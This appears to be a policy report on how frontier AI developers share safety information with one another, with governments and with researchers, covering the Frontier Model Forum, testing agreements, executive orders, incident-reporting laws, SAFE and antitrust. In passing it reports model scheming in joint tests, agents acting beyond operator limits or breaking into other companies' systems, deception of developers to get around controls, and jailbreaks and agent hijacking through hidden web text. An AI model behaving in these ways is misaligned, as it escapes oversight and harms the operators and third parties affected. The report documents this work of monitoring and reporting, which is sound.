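- **Scheming:** o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, in which a model deceptively pursues its own aims.

The results are not a ranking of the two companies. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using it in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. OpenAI's prompts for testing how models handle conflicting instructions came from people who had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so the prompts may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

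The project was nevertheless a real exchange of safety knowledge. Each company learned how its models behaved under tests it had not designed. The public learned this too, though information shared through the Forum rarely becomes public. The project's subject also matches the pledge, since both teams tried to get around safeguards. But the tests covered only models already on the market, so they could not have prevented a dangerous release. OpenAI launched a new flagship model, GPT-5, after the tests but before the results were published.

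The cooperation was also fragile. Anthropic withdrew the special access shortly after the tests because of a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

OpenAI said the tests were straightforward to run and thought more standard tools would make the next round easier. But Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it requires a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. They thought companies could reach more developers by publishing their tests for anyone to use.

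## What do the companies tell governments?

The pledge covers sharing with governments as well as among companies, but the Frontier Model Forum has so far organised an exchange only among companies. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum wrote that it was still working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". Each developer therefore deals with governments on its own, through testing agreements, private briefings and legally required notices.

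The brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse:

- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, usually voluntary and in both directions. A developer might brief an agency on a new capability or on early red-teaming results before anything has gone wrong.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority that a defined event has happened. The information normally flows one way, and the duty usually comes from a law.
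- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own staff usually lead it, with help from government agencies in serious cases.

Telling an agency that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks is information sharing. If the model later breaks into a hospital's network during a test, notifying the authorities is incident reporting. Shutting the model down and helping the hospital restore its systems is incident response.

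The pledge promises only information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep this separate from mandatory incident reporting because it thinks companies will share less if a voluntary briefing can trigger a reporting duty. It also thinks voluntary channels are better suited to near-misses and early warning signs, and it asks lawmakers to define reportable incidents narrowly. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. The argument still has some merit, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. At a NIST workshop in the same month, the Forum said it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

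### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to send the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to submit new models to CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The agreements cover all four founders of the Forum and xAI, which never signed the pledge.

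An agency can learn more from testing a model than from a briefing, because its staff see the model's answers instead of relying on the developer's summary. But testing covers only part of the pledge. Staff who test a model for a few weeks will not learn how criminals attacked the company's earlier models, or what the company's own red team found, unless the company tells them.

CAISI also has few resources for this work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026; in Spanish, Independent en Español, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August,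 members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarised. A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might now alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expected the center to gain influence and perhaps money. The move could weaken the pledge, because companies may share less with an office they see as political.

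The center also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It still publishes some work. In late October Scale AI, a signatory outside the Forum, released a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models and found that they answered most of the questions they had themselves recognised as possibly dual-use. The partners keep the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

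Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models before release. It depends on the developers' consent, because no British law requires them to hand over a model. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These tests were a good example of the information sharing the companies had pledged, since two governments learned about unreleased or newly released models and the public could read a summary of the results.

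It is unclear how freely American companies may still give Britain such access. In August 2026 the Trump administration completed a framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists, among other unanswered questions, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, companies would need Washington's permission to use this way of carrying out the pledge in Britain.

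### The 2026 executive order

That framework stems from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed Anthropic's announcement in April that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The review it provides for has four steps:

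1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
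4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The article describes the 30 days as a period before public release, but under the order the period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which will usually be earlier. The government could therefore see a model well before the public does.

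The order is more precise than the pledge about timing and recipients, but it covers less. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify, even though its abilities would clearly count as "dangerous capabilities" under the pledge. The order also does not cover companies' own findings about jailbreaks or attackers.

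In return, the order offers developers protection for their secrets, including nondisclosure terms and measures against leaks by government staff. It creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so how well those secrets are protected depends on the unpublished framework and on other laws. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported in July that it was unclear what companies would gain and give up by submitting models, which raised questions about whether the scheme would work.

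An official said on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and Conner wrote in mid-October that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Two days after the framework was completed, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, on the news site Defense One, that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. The timing suggests that these measures overlap with the framework, but they might equally include a separate exchange of information. Secrecy about test methods is defensible, since a developer could train a model to pass known tests. It is harder to see why the government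 needs to hide the list of participating companies or the general terms.

### Voluntary sharing under pressure

The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a jailbreak that worked only in narrow cases. It restored access at the end of June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blames the episode partly on obstacles to information sharing. She writes that government and industry had no common set of facts and made up the rules as they went.

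Two weeks later, by contrast, OpenAI told officials about its plans and the capabilities of GPT-5.6 before launching the model on 26 June. At their request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. According to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes the administration, argues that this scheme is voluntary in name only. Adam Conner, who wrote both this paper and the article on the framework's open questions, sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. He mainly objects that the president decides in secret, without rules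 from Congress or review by the courts.

Conner's evidence supports a claim of government pressure better than a claim of a complete licensing system. OpenAI followed a request, not an order, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch "bad news". The episode is still the clearest evidence that a signatory tells the US government about a model's capabilities before launch. It is weak evidence that the pledge caused the disclosure, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose access to its market.

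Pressure may also make companies share less. A company that expects officials to withdraw a product over a jailbreak has a reason to delay reporting the next one. The government can reduce this risk by stating in advance which findings would lead to restrictions and how a company can respond.

### Voluntary reports of agents that escape control

Since October 2026 the US government has also asked developers to report when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, acts beyond its instructions. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling such events during training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that break their operator's limits. A "near-miss" creates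 a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one.

A developer first makes any report the law requires. It can then voluntarily send details of the incident or near-miss to CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. The agencies also advise developers to notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with them.

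In the Forum's terms, this is incident reporting without a legal duty. The invitation to report near-misses brings it closer to the pledge, because a near-miss can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt. But the definition of "uninstructed" excludes much of what the pledge covers. If an attacker hijacks an agent through hidden text on a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, because an adversary directed them. The same reasoning excludes most jailbreaks. Companies that want to report attacks on safeguards to the government must use another channel.

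According to the National Law Review, the practices will likely become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. That could encourage reporting, though it might also make lawyers more careful about what a report contains.

The White House accord of 29 September adds little about what companies tell governments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. An auditor would learn a great deal about a company's models, but the government would learn the findings only if the auditor had to pass them on.

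### Planned federal centers

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a permanent AI information sharing and analysis center under the Department of Homeland Security. Industries such as banking already have such centers, where companies swap warnings about cyberattacks. The AI center would share information about AI-related security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals. It would mainly serve organizations that AI might harm, although developers could supply some of the warnings.

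There is no public sign that the center had opened by December 2026. Other parts of the plan have progressed faster. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by NIST and CAISI staff, quoted the plan's call to include AI in the government's existing arrangements for incident response. The October practices carry out part of that recommendation.

The June executive order does not mention the planned center. It assigns a related task to an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury was to form within 30 days with volunteers from the AI industry and critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks the ones it finds and helps distribute patches. This work can protect the public from what AI models can do, because they now find such flaws quickly. But the order limits the clearinghouse to software flaws, which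 leaves out jailbreaks, so it is a poor substitute for the center for carrying out the pledge.

Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers in the United States bring together information from several organisations so that analysts can study it in one place. She argues that channels built for cybersecurity will not be enough for biological threats. Companies and agencies already have ways to exchange at least unclassified information about cyberattacks, which are common, but no comparable channel exists for biological attacks, which are rare. Information about who is trying to misuse AI for biological attacks is also highly classified, so a developer may not know which of its model's abilities matter most to a real attacker.

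Several research organisations have reached similar conclusions. According to Hersman, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for AI risk information, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with frontier developers, and the Center for a New American Security recommends wider exchange with the industry. Many specialists thus see a gap, but their agreement does not settle which agency should fill it. A new center would also add to the existing recipients, which include CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security.

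### Laws that require incident reports

The federal government has no general power to demand safety reports from frontier developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required some reports on training and safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes. States and the European Union have introduced their own requirements.

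California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, without permission, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

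Only the last of these clearly covers a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. If thieves copied a model's weights but nobody was injured, the first item would not require the developer to report the theft. The law would not cover most jailbreaks either. But SB 53 does require the largest developers to send the office regular summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are compulsory but do not depend on an incident, so they fall between the Forum's categories. They may give California more of the early knowledge that the pledge is about than the incident reports do.

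New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these mainly by their results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the definition refers to AI systems, which are finished products, and fits the underlying models poorly. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not cover an incident inside its own laboratory before any product exists.

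The Commission has tried to close part of this gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model or its infrastructure as a serious incident. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and others have signed, uses similar wording. A theft of weights that falls outside California's definition could therefore be reportable in Europe even if nobody was hurt. But as LawAI stresses, neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, so a company that disagreed with this reading could challenge it.

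The table compares the main channels now in use or written into law.

| Channel | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Secrecy and onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements (voluntary) | CAISI | A major new model | Before release | CAISI may send feedback to the developer |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | US government, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | A model that reaches a classified cyber threshold | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nondisclosure terms; assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
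| October 2026 practices (voluntary) | CAISI and the NSA | A control incident or near-miss | After any report that the law requires | Developers also inform affected parties and share lessons with suppliers and customers |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, to a suitable authority | Exempt from public records requests; the office may pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government |
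| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | A safety incident | 72 hours | The office is to issue annual reports |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

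A single event could require several reports. If a model disrupted a European power grid and caused deaths in California, its developer might have to file an initial report in Europe within two days and another in California within 15 days. Each report would go to a different authority and follow a different definition of an incident. None of these laws requires the authority to warn other developers. A rival whose model has the same weakness may learn of it only if California or the AI Office chooses to pass the information on, or if the company tells the Forum.

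The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, could simplify reporting. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent review. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the wider legislative package, says the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that Congress might combine the bill with related ones for a vote in December. Reporting to one federal recipient would save companies duplicate work and give the federal government the reports that states now collect. But if Congress chose a high threshold for reportable incidents, governments might learn less than they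 do under the state laws.

### What governments send back

The Forum describes information sharing as a two-way exchange. Most of the official channels are built to move information from companies to governments, and the incident-reporting laws do not entitle the reporting company to anything in return. Evidence of useful replies comes mainly from the voluntary channels.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These examples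 show that an agency can give a developer information it needs and did not have, but OpenAI chose to publish these successes, so they do not show how often government tests find nothing or how often a company ignores the results.

A more recent exchange concerned cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies disclosed in a joint statement that American AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies assessed these with the companies and concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The statement does not name the companies or the affected systems.

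This is close to what the pledge describes. The companies reported what their models had made possible, the government contributed expertise that few companies have, and the public received a warning without instructions for an attack. But this may be an unusually easy case. No company gains commercially when the encryption its customers use is broken, and the discoveries made the models look capable. A company would find it harder to volunteer that its safeguards had failed.

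Governments hold back information too. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", the same loose phrase as in the pledge. Because the tests are classified, a company may not learn exactly why its model crossed the threshold, which would make the problem harder to fix. Intelligence about attackers is even more sensitive, because revealing it may expose how an agency obtained it. Security clearances for a few employees at each developer could help, although those employees would still have to turn secret warnings into changes that their uncleared colleagues could make.

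### Have the new laws ended the pledge?

The companies intended their commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not end the commitments, because the companies had made them themselves, three months before Biden signed the order. The voluntary terms of Executive Order 14409 and the October practices do not end them either, because a scheme that companies may decline is hardly a regulation.

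SB 53 and the EU AI Act are more serious candidates to replace the voluntary commitments. Both are in force, apply to the largest signatories, and deal with catastrophic or systemic risks from advanced models. They also cover several of the other commitments, including public reporting, risk assessment and the security of model weights. Since the 2023 text does not specify a country, a company could reasonably argue that these laws now cover the subject and that its voluntary promises are no longer needed.

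The argument is weak for the information-sharing pledge because neither law makes companies share anything with one another, which is half of what the heading promises. Both laws also set a much higher threshold for reporting. If a developer discovered a reliable jailbreak for biological questions but found no sign that anyone had used it, that information would be central to the pledge, yet the developer would probably not have to report it to California or the EU. California's regular risk summaries narrow this gap for one government but do not cover attacks on safeguards in general.

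The argument for expiry could succeed if "issues" means AI safety as a whole and the eight commitments expire together. The sentence on duration does refer to "these voluntary commitments" in the plural. But under that reading, a law on one subject could cancel promises on quite different ones, including the commitment to use AI against cancer. It is more sensible to consider each commitment separately, in which case the information-sharing pledge remains in force. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen the case for expiry because Congress would be regulating the same companies nationally, but a duty to report incidents would not cover sharing between companies, which would still depend on the pledge.

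## What reaches researchers, civil society and other companies?

In the last sentence of the pledge, the companies promise to "engage closely" with civil society and academia, "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief defines information sharing more broadly, as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. But only the Forum's six member companies exchange information under the 2025 agreement. Outsiders mostly get published guidance and research grants, and a few evaluators get closer access to models.

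### Published guidance

The Frontier Model Forum publishes issue briefs, technical reports and the comments it submits to public consultations. It works on areas including biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks and the frameworks in which developers explain how they will manage severe dangers. Anyone can read these publications, including developers too small to join.

Most of the publications discussed so far give general guidance on how to do a type of work, such as red-teaming, rather than specific facts about a particular model or attack. An example of a specific fact is that a certain wording makes one company's model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The Forum's brief on adversarial distillation explains the methods that copiers use, but a developer needs account details or internet addresses to block a copier. The Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks helps an outside researcher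 judge how serious a jailbreak is, but she still has to find the jailbreak herself.

Specific facts reach the public mainly when a company decides to publish them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the results of their joint tests in 2025. In Paris on 9 November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, promised to provide information about known risks, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This could make more facts public, and non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, and how much is published will depend largely on who decides which results are sensitive.

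### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum launched its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the fund as an important part of fulfilling the White House commitment to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. That commitment is separate from the information-sharing pledge, and the fund suits it better because grants pay researchers to find things out for themselves.

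The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in 2024, to researchers it had invited to work on new ways of evaluating frontier models. A second round followed in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared over $5 million. The Forum did not publish individual grant sizes, but the average was at least $450,000. The fund's call for cybersecurity projects had offered $350,000 to $600,000 for up to a year's work.

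| Recipient, December 2025 | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without access to their inner workings |
| California Institute of Technology | AI that detects biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks |
| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in large language models |
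| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments |
| Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people |
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers |
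| University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of agents |

These sums matter to a university laboratory, but the fund supports only research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. A recipient may therefore discover a dangerous capability only after the public can use it.

Some of the resulting work is available to other researchers. With the fund's support, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers could obtain the test. A developer can run it on a model months before release, but the grant gives SecureBio no right to do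 so. The fund therefore moves at least as much knowledge from researchers to companies as from companies to researchers.

### Access for outside evaluators

An evaluator with access to a company's internal systems can learn more than a researcher who uses the public product. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). These evaluators could see unreleased models and early test results, which the fund's recipients normally cannot.

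Other companies had promised less by that summer. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI developers, credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. But it also found that the safety frameworks of the leading developers, including Anthropic, sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. How much Anthropic's promise helps outsiders depends on the evaluators' confidentiality terms as well as their access, because even deep access does little for the wider research community if the evaluators cannot publish what they find.

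### Should safety findings stay behind closed doors?

The Frontier Model Forum withholds some material because it could be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. In its February 2026 update, the Forum said it wanted to share some tools that were "too sensitive to release publicly" with the wider safety community. With Forum funding, Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. In June 2025 the Forum was withholding the prompts until reviewers had assessed their hazards.

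The Forum planned an even stricter process for a laboratory study that it funded with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices would attempt a multi-step biological procedure, one group with an AI model and the other with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would conduct a review to determine whether and when the results were published. A finding that AI greatly helped novices would matter to the public, but the details might show an attacker which tasks to give a model.

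Closed exchange may also let companies share results they would refuse to publish. A company's lawyers and press officers may approve sending an awkward result to five other companies because the risk of embarrassment is smaller than with publication. Outsiders lose nothing in such cases, since the company would otherwise have told nobody.

But a private channel can replace publication. If a company sends its rivals a better method for detecting scheming and then sees no need to publish it, university researchers may spend a year reinventing it. They also cannot check the original for mistakes, and engineers at six companies with similar products may all overlook the same one. The public cannot judge whether the Forum is an effective safety body or mainly good publicity without knowing how much staff time the members give it and what its work has changed.

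The case for secrecy depends on the material. It is strong for a working jailbreak for biological questions, which attackers could use at once. A technique that makes models refuse such questions more reliably is usually much safer to publish, although a detailed description might help someone get around it. The Virology Capabilities Test offers a compromise for material in between, since researchers can obtain the questions without the Forum posting them publicly. The Forum could use the same method for more of what its members exchange. In February it said it hoped to provide more detail later in the year about its test datasets and its guidance on model outputs for dual-use requests.

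### The pilot with companies outside the Forum

Companies outside the Forum need specific facts more urgently than most academics do, because they have users to protect. In the same February update, the Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", but it did not name any company or give a date.

There is no public sign that this pilot had begun by December 2026. In May the Forum still described an exchange among its own members, and in June Meserole named only those six companies as parties to the agreement when he spoke to Congress. A private trial is possible, but developers have no published procedure for joining. The plan also starts with frontier companies, so a small firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model would have to wait longer.

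### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, a much broader group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the alliance as a group of over 120 organisations. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat contributed to the draft. None of these five companies belongs to the Forum, though Nvidia and Red Hat's owner, IBM, signed the White House commitments. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, had a direct interest because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems during a test in July.

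The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) sets out the draft principles. Members would report security incidents and near-misses in confidence and promptly notify the organisations affected. Reviewers would look for causes throughout the system, including the model, its safeguards, its tools and the people operating it, without assigning blame. The proposal follows the example of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the whole industry can learn from them.

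Members would have to report three kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

- an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

The draft also contains deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

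Near-misses may be the most valuable information to share. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents need to know about it. He added that ordinary software warnings work badly for agents because there is often no single flaw to patch. SAFE could instead publish tests and detection rules that any organisation can apply. These would be more useful to outsiders than general guidance, and would not identify the company that had the incident.

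The scheme also has gaps. The events on the list are mostly cybersecurity events, so a case in which a model gave a user dangerous advice about a biological virus would not clearly qualify. The draft puts members' existing contracts, including promises of confidentiality, ahead of sharing, as the revised commitments of September 2023 do. The exchange will also receive little information about the most advanced models if their developers do not join. In August SAFE was still a proposal open for comment, with no reports to analyse.

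### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a different kind of body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on common standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

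The three companies modeled the planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but the planned authority would have no government oversight. The companies originally wanted oversight, but gave up on it for now when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

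李 describes the plan in detail in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting in Chinese. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have already made. If it did this for the 2023 pledge, it could set the deadlines and minimum content that the pledge lacks. The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, which might duplicate CAISI's work.

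Membership was also unsettled. The planners did not expect to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could hinder competitors, especially developers of open models. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

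The table compares the two proposals with the Forum.

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six large developers | Developers, users of AI, cloud providers, infrastructure operators, independent researchers and others | Undecided; three developers are planning it |
| Content | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Security incidents and near-misses | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
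| Control | A board of member companies | Independent governance that no single company controls; governments may observe | Industry, without government oversight |
| Status | Members have exchanged information since the 2025 agreement | Draft published for comment in August 2026 | Launch hoped for by early 2027 |

SAFE would help outsiders most, because independent researchers could take part and smaller companies could use its findings. The standards authority might produce better incident reports, but the published accounts do not specify whether anyone beyond the reporting company and the authority would see them. Neither proposal yet gives a small developer a way to learn of a biological jailbreak that the Forum's members already know about. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for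 digital technologies, argued in October that information sharing and incident reporting cannot depend on "ad hoc arrangements".

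## Does antitrust law stop companies from sharing safety information?

US antitrust law lets rivals share information about most jailbreaks, attackers and safety tests. It is stricter about sharing plans for future products, and courts may treat an agreement to delay a product as automatically illegal. AI companies say that fear of the law has discouraged even low-risk exchanges of information. Several current and former antitrust officials respond that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

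### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main American law against cartels. Its first section bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so the Supreme Court interprets the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains.

A plaintiff must prove an agreement between at least two separate companies. The agreement can be oral, and courts can infer one from conduct, but a company that acts alone does not break Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. If OpenAI reads about a jailbreak in a paper by Anthropic and repairs its own model, the two companies have not made an agreement. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, however, have signed an agreement to exchange information. A plaintiff could easily prove that agreement,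 so any dispute would be about whether it harmed competition.

Courts use two main tests to decide that. Under the per se rule, some kinds of agreement are unlawful whatever their actual effects and whatever the companies' reasons. Price fixing, dividing up customers or territories, and limiting output usually fall under this rule. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court set out in its modern form in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

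1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The defendants show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff shows that the defendants could have achieved the benefit in a less harmful way.

Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason. Whether a court applies that test or the per se rule often decides the case, because defendants under the per se rule are not allowed to justify their conduct.

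The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil antitrust cases, and the department can also prosecute crimes. State attorneys general and private parties can sue too. Private parties bring most antitrust suits, and can recover three times their losses if they win. So even if the federal agencies promised leniency, customers, competitors and states could still sue AI companies.

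### When an exchange of information breaks the law

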